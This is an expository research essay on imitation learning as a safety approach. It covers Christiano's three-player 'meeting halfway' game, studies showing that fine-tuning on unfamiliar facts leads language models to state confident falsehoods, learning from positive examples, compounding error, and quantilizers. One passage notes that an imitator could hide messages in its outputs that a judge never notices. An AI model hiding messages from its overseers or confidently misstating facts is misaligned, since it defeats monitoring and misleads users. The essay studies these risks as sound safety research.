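One could reply that the measures went wrong because they treated a slow stack as completely different from a fast one. If we record only whether the blocks end up stacked, the person succeeds in 95% of trials, and so does a robot with f = 0.05. All the divergences are then zero, and training should produce a robot that usually stacks the blocks, slowly. It would also drop them in one trial out of twenty, even if it could succeed every time, because it copies the person's failure rate too.

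This works for blocks because somebody has already decided that seven extra seconds don't matter and that a collapse does. But the category "stacked" also covers a robot that glues the blocks together, or knocks a cup off the table while reaching for them. A person would never do either, but the score can no longer detect it. For an AI that handles email, a category such as "paid the invoice" would include paying it from somebody else's account.

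We could instead use a graded score. Suppose the designer sets a small penalty for replacing a fast stack with a slow one and a large penalty for replacing it with a collapse. The robot that usually succeeds now scores better than the one that always fails, but only because the designer penalized slowness less than failure. For a robot that catches falling glasses, arriving seven seconds late is the same as failing, so the penalties would have to be different.

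So the designer must list the differences that matter, or set a penalty for each one. Imitation was attractive because it didn't require this. The list may still be easier to write than a complete goal, since the human's behaviour sets the target for everything the score measures. But the guarantee then covers only the differences on the list.

### Ignoring what the robot can't do

Roboticists face this problem in practice when they record human movements and train a robot with a different body to copy them. One approach is to give less weight to demonstrations the robot can't follow. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (2021) did this with a "feasibility score" for each demonstration.

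In *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026) tested a case very close to Christiano's example. They simulated a point that had to travel 8 metres without exceeding a speed limit, and gave it twenty demonstrations along nearly the same path, ten within the limit and ten too fast. A standard method, which trains the imitator against a judge, reached the goal in only 15% of trials.

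Takebayashi and colleagues then trained a second network on the movements the point had actually made. Demonstrated movements that this network could reconstruct accurately were probably feasible, so they got a high weight. As the point gained experience, more of the slow demonstrations counted. The success rate rose to 90%.

They also recorded people picking up an object and used the recordings to train a four-legged robot with a gripper. Some of the recorded movements were deliberately too fast or too steep. On the real robot, the standard method succeeded in 6 of 40 trials and the weighted method in 30. Another method weights demonstrations without checking whether the robot can follow them. In simulation, copying a person this way sometimes tilted the robot so far that its gripper hit the ground and couldn't close, which was nothing like what the person had done.

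But this approach needs some successful demonstrations that the robot can follow. Half of the demonstrations for the moving point were slow enough for this. The person in Christiano's example never stacks slowly, so if we discarded every demonstration the robot can't follow, we would lose all the successes and keep the failures.

### Meeting halfway

Christiano himself proposed changing what the person does. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a game with three players. Hugh is the person, Arthur is the AI in training, and Eva is a second AI that looks at each attempt and guesses whether Hugh or Arthur made it. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass for Arthur but must always complete the task.

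In the block-stacking case, Eva would quickly learn that a 3-second stack means Hugh, so Hugh would slow down to 10 seconds. Since Hugh always completes the task, a collapse would now identify Arthur. Arthur's best response is to stack the blocks slowly too. Eva can then no longer tell them apart, and all the divergences are zero. Because Hugh now stacks slowly himself, Arthur's slow stacking no longer breaks the promise.

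Arthur is rewarded only for passing as Hugh, not for its effects on the world. Hugh does all the deliberate planning for the task, and Christiano thought this made a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. Hugh would also be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so if Eva can recognise one, she has strong evidence that the action was Arthur's.

Hugh wouldn't have to take part in every decision. Most of the time, Arthur would choose an action and the system would carry it out. Occasionally, at random or when another system suspected an error, the system would pause. Hugh would choose his own action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva would guess which action was Arthur's. Arthur would gain a point if Eva guessed wrong and lose one if she guessed right. Since Arthur couldn't count on any action escaping this test, it would have to choose each one as if it would be tested.

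The method can teach Arthur only tasks that both Arthur and Hugh can complete in ways Eva can't distinguish. This "intersection" of their abilities may be much smaller than what either can do alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way to move at all. The game gets stuck when Eva finds a rule that separates Hugh's ways of doing a task from Arthur's, and neither player can learn to do it the other's way.

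Christiano compared the game with the method in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), which trains a program to copy an expert by repeating two steps. The program first looks for a scoring rule under which the expert beats every policy tried so far. It then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that does well under that rule. The scoring rule corresponds to Eva, and the reinforcement learner to Arthur.

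Each rule is a weighted sum of features, which for driving might include speed and distance from other cars. If the program's average for every feature is close to the expert's, its total score is close too, whatever the weights are, as long as they aren't too large. So Abbeel and Ng could guarantee performance near the expert's without finding out what the expert wanted. However, they take the features as known, so somebody has again chosen which differences count.

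Their guarantee also assumes that the learner can do as well as the human under any such rule. Christiano's companion Arbital post, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, gives an example where this assumption fails. In a video game, the human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't learn to do. Eva may learn to judge that any player who collects a star is human. An AI trained under this rule keeps trying to collect stars, and may finish with very few points even if it could have matched the human's score without them.

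Under Christiano's proposal, the human looks at Eva's rule and stops collecting stars, then tries to score as highly as possible in other ways. Eva looks for a new difference and the process repeats. The human can adjust easily if the difference is a single star. But the AI may follow a different kind of path through the whole game, which a human may be unable to copy. Christiano suggested that other AI systems could help, for example by carrying out instructions like "move to point X" for the human player.

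Hugh also has to understand what Eva has learned. If the rule is a short weighted sum, he can read the weights, but a large neural network has no short list of weights to read. Eva would have to explain its judgments, or Hugh would have to work them out by trial and error. Christiano also noted that experiments with similar games suggested Eva and Arthur need roughly equal ability, and that the game alone won't raise Arthur above the intersection. For that, Hugh would need help from AI systems trained in earlier rounds, and Christiano was unsure how often this would work.

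Even when the game succeeds, it shows only that Arthur does nothing that Eva can recognise as unlike Hugh. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, Jessica Taylor's short survey of training methods, illustrates how much this can leave out. If people always solve their Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't, a judge can catch it by checking the solutions. But an imitator that produces pictures of cats could hide messages in them, and the judge might never notice.

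Taylor compared this with "retrodiction", in which the imitator assigns probabilities to possible answers and is scored on the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. The imitator gains nothing by hiding messages, because nobody is judging its own output. But the score doesn't show whether the imitator is bad in absolute terms. An imitator that has never solved a Sudoku may still get a score that looks reasonable if nobody knows how high the score could be. Even if a task is easy to imitate, there may also be no model that can efficiently assign these probabilities.

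### Language models that copy answers they don't know

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that fine-tuning a language model on example answers is a form of retrodiction and minimises the forward KL. But some of those answers may contain facts the model doesn't know.

A model might be trained to imitate an archivist who looks up people's birthdays in a register the model has never seen. The archivist always gives the right date, but the model can do no better than assign each of the 365 days the same probability, for an average loss of ln 365, or 5.9 nats. If it assigned half its probability to "I don't know", the loss would rise to 6.6 nats, because the archivist never says that. Training therefore teaches the model to name a date as confidently as the archivist does, and on new people it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

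This is the block-stacking problem again. The model can't give the correct date, and we want it to admit that it doesn't know, but the archivist never demonstrates this. The outcome is worse in one respect: the robot fails only in ways that the person sometimes does, but the model states false dates, which the archivist never does.

In *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021), Leo Gao explained that a model learns to be overconfident if the demonstrator knows more than it does, and underconfident if the demonstrator knows less. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed the causes of false answers in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he described fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on knowledge already in the network. On this view, examples that require knowledge the network lacks teach the model to guess.

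Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this most directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They predicted that a model given an unfamiliar question would make a "blind guess", meaning whatever answer would have done best across the unfamiliar examples in its training. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D when the question was familiar, but were always B or C when it was unfamiliar. On new questions, the less familiar the topic was, the closer the model came to choosing B and C half the time each, even when the right answer was A or D.

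Kang and colleagues then used trivia questions. A model trained on the true answer to every training question gave more false answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. A third model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned to questions at random. It still answered "I don't know" sometimes, but no more often when it lacked the answer.

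Rewards had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues gave models 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. When they also took away 3 points for "I don't know", the models guessed on unfamiliar questions. When there was no penalty for "I don't know", the models gave that answer instead. A random guess among four options scores −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

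More accurate demonstrations can even make a model less accurate. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 to write short biographies. They trained one version on biographies the original model had written from memory, in which about 39% of the facts were correct, and another on biographies it had written with the help of a search system, in which 55% were correct. After training, 37.9% of the first version's facts were correct, compared with 35.7% of the second's. The difference was small, but it grew when they added training on pairs of biographies, with the search-assisted one marked as preferred and the unassisted one as rejected. Accuracy then fell to 23.5%, and the average biography contained about 35 errors.

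Learning unknown facts can also damage what a model already knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times before training, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then varied the share of unknown facts in a training set of fixed size. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and they did little harm if training stopped early. But when a model was trained only on unknown facts, its test accuracy fell from 37.5% at its early stopping point to 25.8% once it had memorised its training examples. For the facts it had originally known best, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

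When a model was trained on a mixture of half known and half unknown facts, its accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% with longer training. Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. So over the whole test, false answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but correct ones also fell, from 43% to about 36%. With the replaced answers, training for longer did not reduce the accuracy of the answers the model gave.

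Gekhman and colleagues thought the model had probably learned a habit of giving ungrounded answers, since training on unknown facts about where places are also made it worse at questions such as who founded a company. A newer study by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, points to a different cause. The researchers reproduced the effect in newer models, with a drop of about 15 percentage points on facts the model had known. They then taught a model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some of the places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes.

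The new facts seemed to be overwriting similar old ones. A habit of guessing should have caused damage with both kinds of name, but accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million realistic names and never by more than 4 with random codes, although the model learned both kinds of fact equally well. In a smaller test with names that were part realistic and part code, the damage increased with their similarity to real places. When Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier predictions, the drop of 15 points shrank to about 2. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding, that the words of a newly learned answer become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

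This weakens Gekhman and colleagues' result as evidence for Christiano's argument, because forgetting an old fact is different from imitating knowledge one never had. It also offers another explanation for why "I don't know" helped, since a model trained that way has no new facts to store. But it doesn't explain the experiments by Kang and colleagues, in which the models' guesses followed the pattern of the unfamiliar answers, and changing those answers changed the guesses. The model's false answers probably come from both forgetting and imitating knowledge it never had.

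In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested the problem on ordinary conversational training data. They broke the example answers into separate claims and tested whether the original model could recall each one by asking it several questions. They made three training sets for Qwen 3 4B, a small open model. The model could recall all of the factual claims that depended on knowledge in one set, half of them in another and none in the third. Each set had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals.

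When asked to write 500 biographies, the model trained on known claims refused 214 times, and evidence supported 51.8% of the claims in the biographies it wrote. The model trained on unknown claims refused only 4 times, and evidence supported 39.1% of its claims. For the half-and-half model, the figure was 39.5%. All three were trained on the same number of refusals, so the difference probably came from the other training examples. If a model is trained on confident answers to questions it can't answer, it doesn't learn to refuse based on whether it knows the answer. The random "I don't know" answers in Kang and colleagues' experiment had the same effect.

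Becker and colleagues' results also show that a model trained to be honest about gaps in its knowledge can become less helpful. Their main method removes from the training answers any claims that the model can't recall. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised the share of biography claims that were supported from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the total number of supported claims fell by about half because the model refused 252 of the 500 requests. The model also refused more questions that had answers. Training on the model's own answers, as Lin and colleagues had recommended, did not improve the results in this setting.

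Later stages of training can also reduce the problem. Becker and colleagues compared public versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. After fine-tuning on example answers, it refused 9 of the 500 biography requests, and evidence supported 30.7% of its claims. After further training on preferences between answers, followed by reinforcement learning, it refused 229, and the supported share rose to 51.8%.

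## What a finite set of demonstrations can rule out

Suppose the machine could do everything the person does, and was limited only by what it can learn from records of her behaviour. Because the records contain only what she did, they leave out both the acts she would never commit and the acts that haven't come up yet, with nothing to distinguish the two.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how badly a learner can go wrong when its demonstrations fit more than one hypothesis. Every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under one hypothesis only 0 is ever correct, and under the other both answers are correct. The first is true, so a demonstrator who is always right answers 0 every time. But someone who thought both answers were correct might also have answered 0 every time, so the second hypothesis fits the records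 equally well. A learner that only tries to make the records as probable as possible may choose a policy that answers 0 to every recorded question and 1 to every other question. If nearly all future questions are new, it will be wrong nearly every time.

A real neural network probably wouldn't do this, because networks tend to extend a pattern they have seen a thousand times. But then the network's way of generalising, rather than the records, rules out the answer 1.

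### Acts that never appear in the records

If a person commits some act with probability p at each decision, the chance that it never appears in n independent decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about (ln 20)/n, or roughly 3/n. So if an act never appears in n demonstrations, we can be 95% confident that the person's rate is below about 3/n, but the demonstrations alone can't rule out smaller rates at that confidence.

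With a million demonstrations, the limit is three in a million. An AI service that makes a billion decisions a day could commit the act 3,000 times a day and stay within that limit. Lowering the limit to one in a billion, or one act a day, would require three billion demonstrations. A person recording a thousand decisions a day would take about 8,000 years to supply them.

The training loss is no more sensitive. If an imitator gives a probability of q = 3/n to something the person never does, the earlier formula for the forward KL, −ln(1 − q), shows that its total loss over all n records can rise by as little as 3 nats. A developer would never notice that increase in a million records.

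The 3/n limit is an upper bound, and the true rate may well be zero. The limit assumes that the demonstrations are independent, which they often aren't. If a clerk's honesty depends on what sort of day she is having, and her million emails come from 300 days, then n is closer to 300, and the records can't rule out that she does something terrible on one day in a hundred.

The obvious way to make an imitator safe is to let it do only what the records show the demonstrator doing, but then it couldn't do anything else she would do. A method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the total probability of these unrecorded acts as roughly the share of the records that appear exactly once. If 200,000 of a million recorded acts appear only once, about 20% of her future acts will be ones that the records don't contain. A useful imitator therefore has to guess which unrecorded acts she would be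 willing to do.

People make such guesses well. We can be confident that a particular clerk won't set fire to the office without reading three billion of the clerk's emails, because we already know a lot about how people behave and what fires do. A model trained on a large amount of human text may have learned the same things, and this is the best reason to expect that its rate of terrible acts will be far below 3/n. But that expectation depends on the model's general knowledge, and we can't measure how good that knowledge is by counting demonstrations.

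### Learning from positive examples only

Computer scientists have studied a simplified version of this problem since the 1960s. In it, a "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all the emails a certain person might write. An adversary secretly picks one language from a possibly infinite list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that each eventually appears. The learner can check whether a string belongs to any given candidate, but it doesn't know which candidate the adversary picked, so it can't check whether a string belongs to that language.

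Mark Gold proved in 1967 that, in general, a learner can't eventually identify the true language from examples of it. The difficulty is that these examples can't rule out a guess that is too broad. If the true language is "emails that don't promise a refund" and the learner guesses "all emails", every example it sees will fit the guess. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes how a learner that always picks the first candidate on its list that fits the examples can get stuck this way forever.

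Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, set an easier task. From some point on, the learner must produce only new strings from the true language, but it doesn't have to identify that language. They proved that a single algorithm can do this for every countable list of candidate languages. As *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains, the algorithm keeps only candidates that contain every example so far, and arranges some of them in a chain in which each is a subset of the one before. It produces a string from a candidate near the end of the chain, and considers more of the list as examples accumulate. Once there are enough examples, the chain includes the true language, and every candidate after it is a subset of it. Strings from the end of the chain are then valid, even though the learner never finds out which candidate is the true language.

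This is surprisingly good news for support containment, because an imitator could in principle learn to do only things its demonstrator would do from examples of good behaviour alone, without learning where her limits are. But the theorem assumes that the true language is on the list (realizability), that the examples contain no mistakes, and that every string in the language eventually appears. It doesn't limit how much computation the learner may use. It also guarantees only that the learner will eventually stop producing invalid strings, and neither the learner nor anyone watching can tell when this has happened. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also showed that if the list is finite, a fixed number of examples is enough, and that this number depends only on the list.

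In *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) counted the invalid strings instead. They found that with N candidates, a learner need never produce more than log₂N invalid strings. Their method builds on one from Joshi and colleagues. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1. For each new string, the learner adds up the weights of the candidates that contain it, then produces the string with the highest total. When the next example arrives, the learner drops every candidate that doesn't contain that example. It then doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that didn't contain the learner's last string.

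Because the learner always picks the string with the most weight, the doubling never adds more weight than the dropping removes, so the total weight never exceeds N. But each mistake doubles the weight of the true candidate, so after M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which can't be more than N. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, even though nobody tells it which strings were wrong.

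Making only 19 mistakes in a lifetime would be excellent for a system that sometimes gets a date wrong, but 19 may be far too many for one that could empty a bank account. The mistakes can also come very late, so a long record without any doesn't show that an imitator will make no more. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, two candidate languages have a finite number of strings in common. If that number is a million, a learner can produce valid strings for a million steps and still have to guess at the next step, and the adversary can make that guess wrong.

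A learner that stays at the narrow end of the chain may also produce very little of the language. An imitator that sends only "Thanks, received" and a number could satisfy the theorem. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) notes that the original algorithm sometimes covers a vanishing share of the true language, but a better algorithm always covers at least half, on a measure called lower density. No algorithm can guarantee more. Half is close to perfect here because the learner gets no credit for strings that the adversary reveals first. If the adversary reveals only part of the language, as real records would, the guarantee falls to half of that part's density, according to *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025).

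Validity and breadth conflict more sharply when breadth has to hold everywhere, not just on average. An imitator of a clerk might cover half of everything she writes but almost none of her replies to complaints. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, used a stricter measure that rules out such gaps by requiring good coverage of every sufficiently large region of the language. They showed that a learner that achieves the best possible coverage for one target may then have to accept worse coverage if the target turns out to be another.

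### Why good predictors state falsehoods

The algorithm in the previous theorems keeps its output valid by keeping it narrow. Language models start with a tendency towards breadth, because the forward KL favours it. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a consequence of this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*: under certain assumptions, a good predictor must state falsehoods at a certain rate, even if its training text contains none.

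By a good predictor they mean a calibrated one. If we collect all the claims that a calibrated model makes with a probability of one in a thousand, those claims have an average frequency of one in a thousand in real text. The theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule could predict. Its assumptions are these:

- The training documents are independent samples from a source that doesn't change. Each contains at most one such fact, and all the facts are true.
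- Far more of the possible claims are false than true.
- Given the training data, all the claims missing from it are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency.

Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

rate of falsehoods ≥ share of one-off facts − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. The first term is the Good–Turing estimate again. A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for facts it hasn't seen. Since it can't tell which unseen claims are true, and nearly all of them are false, most of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods. If half of all posts about lunch describe a meal that no other post mentions, about half of the model's own statements about lunch will be false.

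*Innovation* (2026) points out that if the last assumption is weakened, so that unseen claims are equally likely to be true but needn't have the same expected frequency, the error term grows with the size of the training set. The bound then guarantees nothing once the number of documents exceeds roughly the number of unseen claims per fact.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a more general result that doesn't need the facts to be arbitrary. It does still need error-free training data. They used the language model itself as a test of validity. The test material is half valid responses and half random errors, and the model "accepts" a response if it gives it more than a certain small probability. If this test is wrong at a rate e, then the model's own error rate when it generates text is at least

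2e − (valid responses / possible errors) − δ,

where the fraction compares the most valid responses that any prompt has with the fewest errors that any prompt has, and δ measures miscalibration at that one threshold. So a calibrated model that is bad at telling valid outputs from invalid ones will also produce invalid ones. Training tends to make δ small, because δ is the slope of the training loss as one scales up the probabilities above the threshold, and at a minimum of the loss the slope is zero.

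For arbitrary facts, they strengthened the earlier bound and allowed for the answer "I don't know". Here each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from the possible ones. Let s be the share of N training examples whose question gets an answer only once. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

s − 2/(fewest wrong answers to any question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

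A question about someone's birthday has 364 possible wrong answers. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the model gets at least 7.7% of birthdays wrong with a million training examples, and at least 18% with a hundred million. The older bound gives no useful limit for birthdays, because its 300/364 term alone subtracts 82 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues also showed that some calibrated model achieves an error rate of about s, so the bound can't be made much stronger.

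How much of this carries over from facts to acts depends on how arbitrary the acts are. A good model may learn whether a clerk would send the company's money to a stranger, because that depends on her character. But her work also involves many arbitrary details, such as account numbers. When she pays a new supplier, she copies the account number from a contract. An imitator without the contract has to guess the number, like the model that copied the archivist's dates, so it sends the money to a stranger even if it has learned that she wouldn't.

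Errors aren't inevitable for every AI system. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could output "I don't know" for everything else and never be wrong. But it would predict human text very badly, so prediction training wouldn't produce it. Later training could move a model in that direction, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know".

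### How one slip leads to another

An imitator that acts in the world partly determines which situations it faces next, and the theorems about single outputs don't account for this. Suppose a delivery cart learns to steer from recordings of a woman who always keeps it in the middle of the path. The cart drifts a little to the right. The recordings show little steering near the edge, so the cart steers worse there and drifts further, which engineers call *compounding error*. Soon it is in a flower bed, which the recordings don't cover at all.

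Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an imitator's expected number of errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let ε be the imitator's error rate per step in the situations that the person reaches, averaged over a task of T steps. The chance that it makes any error while following the person's path is at most Tε. After the first error, it may get every remaining step wrong, for up to T steps, so the expected number of errors is at most T²ε.

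With ε at 0.001 and T at 1,000, the bound T²ε allows 1,000 errors in 1,000 steps, so it excludes nothing. A cart could reach this limit if it always turned the wrong way out of the depot but would follow the woman's route perfectly from any later point on it. On her recordings, it makes one error in 1,000 steps, so ε is exactly 0.001. In use, it is on the wrong road from the first step and may get all 1,000 steps wrong. If the errors are instead spread evenly over the route and the cart never recovers from one, it still gets about 368 steps wrong on average.

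Ross and Bagnell reduced the bound to about Tε by training the imitator differently, according to a review by Cohen and colleagues. In the example, Tε is 1, or about one error per trip. The person has to take part in the training, so that the imitator is also trained on how she acts after its own slips. The better bound applies to environments that are approximately *recoverable*, meaning that if the imitator makes one wrong move and the person then takes over, the total harm stays small. It is least likely to apply to the worst mistakes, such as wiring the money or deleting the only copy of a file, because the person can't correct them afterward as she could steer a cart back from the edge of a path.

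Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is used to train language models, can do much better than T²ε without the person's help. The imitator follows exactly the path the person would have taken until its first slip. So if the person always acts the same way in the same situation, the chance that the imitator slips at least once in a run is the same whether we test it along the person's runs or its own, and no extra factor for the length of the task appears.

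Suppose the learner chooses from a set of K candidate policies and sees n complete runs. If R is the most that a run can gain or lose in total, then with probability 1 − δ (δ is now just the chance that the guarantee fails) the imitator's expected result is worse than the person's by at most

8R ln(2K/δ) / n.

The formula doesn't depend on the length of the run. To apply it to a disaster that the person never causes, we set R to 1 and score a run only by whether the disaster happens. With a million candidates, a million recorded runs and 95% confidence, the imitator causes the disaster in at most 140 runs out of a million. This is the 3/n limit with 140 in place of 3, and it applies to the imitator itself.

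The guarantee requires that the person's true policy be among the candidates and that the imitator use one shared set of parameters at every step, as language models do. If it learns a separate rule for each step, ln K grows with the number of steps, so the guarantee again depends on the length of the task. For a person whose choices are partly random, the error generally shrinks with 1/√n, much slower than 1/n. But that slower term depends on how much the person's own results vary. If she never causes the disaster, her results on that measure don't vary, and the error shrinks with 1/n apart from a factor of log n.

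A more practical obstacle is that a million candidates is a tiny number. Joshi and colleagues suggest counting every possible setting of a network's parameters, at 32 bits each. For a network with a billion parameters, the formula would give no guarantee until there were more than 170 billion recorded runs. Networks learn from far less data than this, so the count is much too pessimistic, but without a better one the simple formula gives no useful number for real models. Foster and colleagues also tested their prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and longer runs didn't make the imitators worse relative to the expert. Those experiments measured average performance, which reveals little about events that happen once in a million runs.

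Robots that move smoothly are a harder case because their actions, such as steering angles, can take any value. An imitator will almost never match the person's angle exactly, so it "slips" at every step and an argument about the first slip doesn't help. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert is smooth and predictable and the physical system is stable (small disturbances die away by themselves).

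The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own world stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations don't show which world the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it would be a bad imitation. If the learner copies the demonstrations closely, it destabilises one of the worlds, where small errors then multiply. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands did worse than the trained imitators at first but better than all of them in the end.

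The result covers learners that see only the expert's data, don't know the system's dynamics, and produce smooth policies that are deterministic or add the same random noise everywhere. Simchowitz and colleagues found that some popular robotics techniques, such as committing to several actions at a time, avoid the problem in their example. Plain behaviour cloning also works if the expert's demonstrations vary enough to cover the situations around the usual path. But if the physical system is unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error in every case.

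### Forecasting an imitator from its data

These limits concern what we can prove, and an imitator may still be quite easy to predict in practice. Someone who can forecast the training data can forecast much of what the imitator will do. A manager who has read thousands of a clerk's emails knows that about one in fifty offers a discount and that the clerk gets curt on Fridays. A good imitator will offer discounts at about the same rate and get curt on Fridays too. A reinforcement learner trained to maximise sales can't be predicted this way, because no existing emails resemble what it will end up writing.

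This has a mathematical basis. Two forecasters who start with different beliefs and learn from the same data will come to agree about what follows, as long as neither has ruled out in advance something the other considers possible. Here, the forecasters are the manager and the imitator. It can be enough for the manager to keep track of a few features she cares about, such as whether an email makes a promise, even if she couldn't write the emails herself.

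However, the manager has seen no more of the clerk's rare acts than the imitator has, so the 3/n limit applies to her forecasts too. The theorem doesn't establish how soon the two will agree, and they may agree quickly about discounts but very slowly about fraud. Her forecast also fails where the imitator can't match the clerk. For example, she knows that the clerk always enters the right account number, so she would wrongly expect the imitator to do the same. And once the imitator gets into a situation that the clerk never got into, she has nothing to base a forecast on.

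The manager's forecast can still hold under some kinds of deliberate selection. If the company keeps only the imitator's polite emails, the manager can think of the clerk's polite emails and expect more of the same. But the forecast may fail if the company selects for an effect on the world, such as customers agreeing to pay more. The clerk rarely achieved that, and mostly by luck. Emails that achieve it reliably may be of a kind she hardly ever wrote, in which case knowing her emails well won't help the manager guess what they contain.

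## Optimising for reward while staying close to an imitation

A perfect imitator of a clerk writes emails only as good as the clerk's, and developers usually want better ones. They can score the imitator's outputs and train it towards high scores. But every scoring method has errors, and training for high scores tends to exploit them. The usual compromise is to train for high scores while keeping the AI close to a trusted policy. How much protection this gives depends on how the developer measures closeness, and on whether the trusted policy is the person or only a model of the person.

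### Picking at random from a person's best actions

Jessica Taylor designed the *quantilizer* for the easier case, in which the developer knows exactly how likely the person is to take each action. A q-quantilizer ranks the person's possible actions by score and keeps the best ones until the person's total probability of taking one of them reaches q. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by how likely the person is to take each.

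Suppose that when a customer complains, the inbox owner would apologise 60% of the time, offer a refund 30% of the time, phone the customer 9% of the time, and promise a repair that she knows won't happen 1% of the time. If responses are scored by the chance that the customer stays, the false promise might rank first and the phone call second. A maximiser would then make the false promise every time. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top-scoring 10% of the owner's responses, so it would phone nine times out of ten and make the false promise one time in ten. A 0.01-quantilizer samples from only the top 1%, so it would make the false promise every time, just as the maximiser does.

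Let D(a) be the person's probability of action a. The kept actions have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to one. Each kept action then has a probability of D(a)/q, or less if it straddles the cutoff, and each dropped action has a probability of zero. So no action, and therefore no event, is more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the person, which is the ratio bound. With q at 0.01, an event that the person causes once in a million tries has a probability of at most one in 10,000 under the quantilizer.

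Taylor stated the guarantee in terms of cost. It assumes that each action has some hidden cost, never negative, that the score leaves out, but nobody needs to know what these costs are. The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times the person's, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times, according to *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work.

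Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a higher expected score under the same limit. A strategy that made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the person does would break the limit if all of the hidden cost lay in that action. So every strategy that stays within the limit for all possible costs has a ratio bound of 1/q, and the quantilizer gives the best actions as much probability as that bound allows.

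### Quantilizing every step separately

The guarantee applies to whatever the quantilizer ranks. If it ranks complete plans, the bound of 100 applies to the complete plan. If it ranks and chooses one step at a time, each step can multiply the ratio by 100.

If the person would cause an event once in a million tries, the upper limit on its probability is one in 10,000 after one quantilized step and 1% after two. After three steps the limit reaches 100%, so it no longer excludes anything. After five steps the combined ratio is 100⁵, or ten billion.

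This matters less if the total harm is the sum of separate harms. If each of five payments can lose money and none affects the others, the expected total loss is still at most 100 times the person's. The danger is harm that only a combination of steps can cause, like the nine emails that together hand over a bank account.

Ranking complete plans avoids the multiplication but takes a lot of computation. The simplest method is to draw many plans from the person's distribution and choose from the highest-ranked, but finding a plan in the top millionth takes about a million draws. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* describes a much faster algorithm for decisions with many steps, but it assumes that costs at different steps are independent, much like the assumption about payments.

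### When the score leaves out benefits as well as harms

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits the true value of an action into the score and a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive and lowers the value of the person's actions by k on average, then a q-quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus k/q. A strategy that ever does something the person never does has no such lower bound, because that action could be arbitrarily bad.

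The floor can still be too low to be useful. If the inbox owner's replies cause $1 of hidden harm on average, a 0.01-quantilizer's replies could cause $100 on average. The quantilizer then has a better guarantee than copying her only if its replies score, on average, more than $99 higher than hers.

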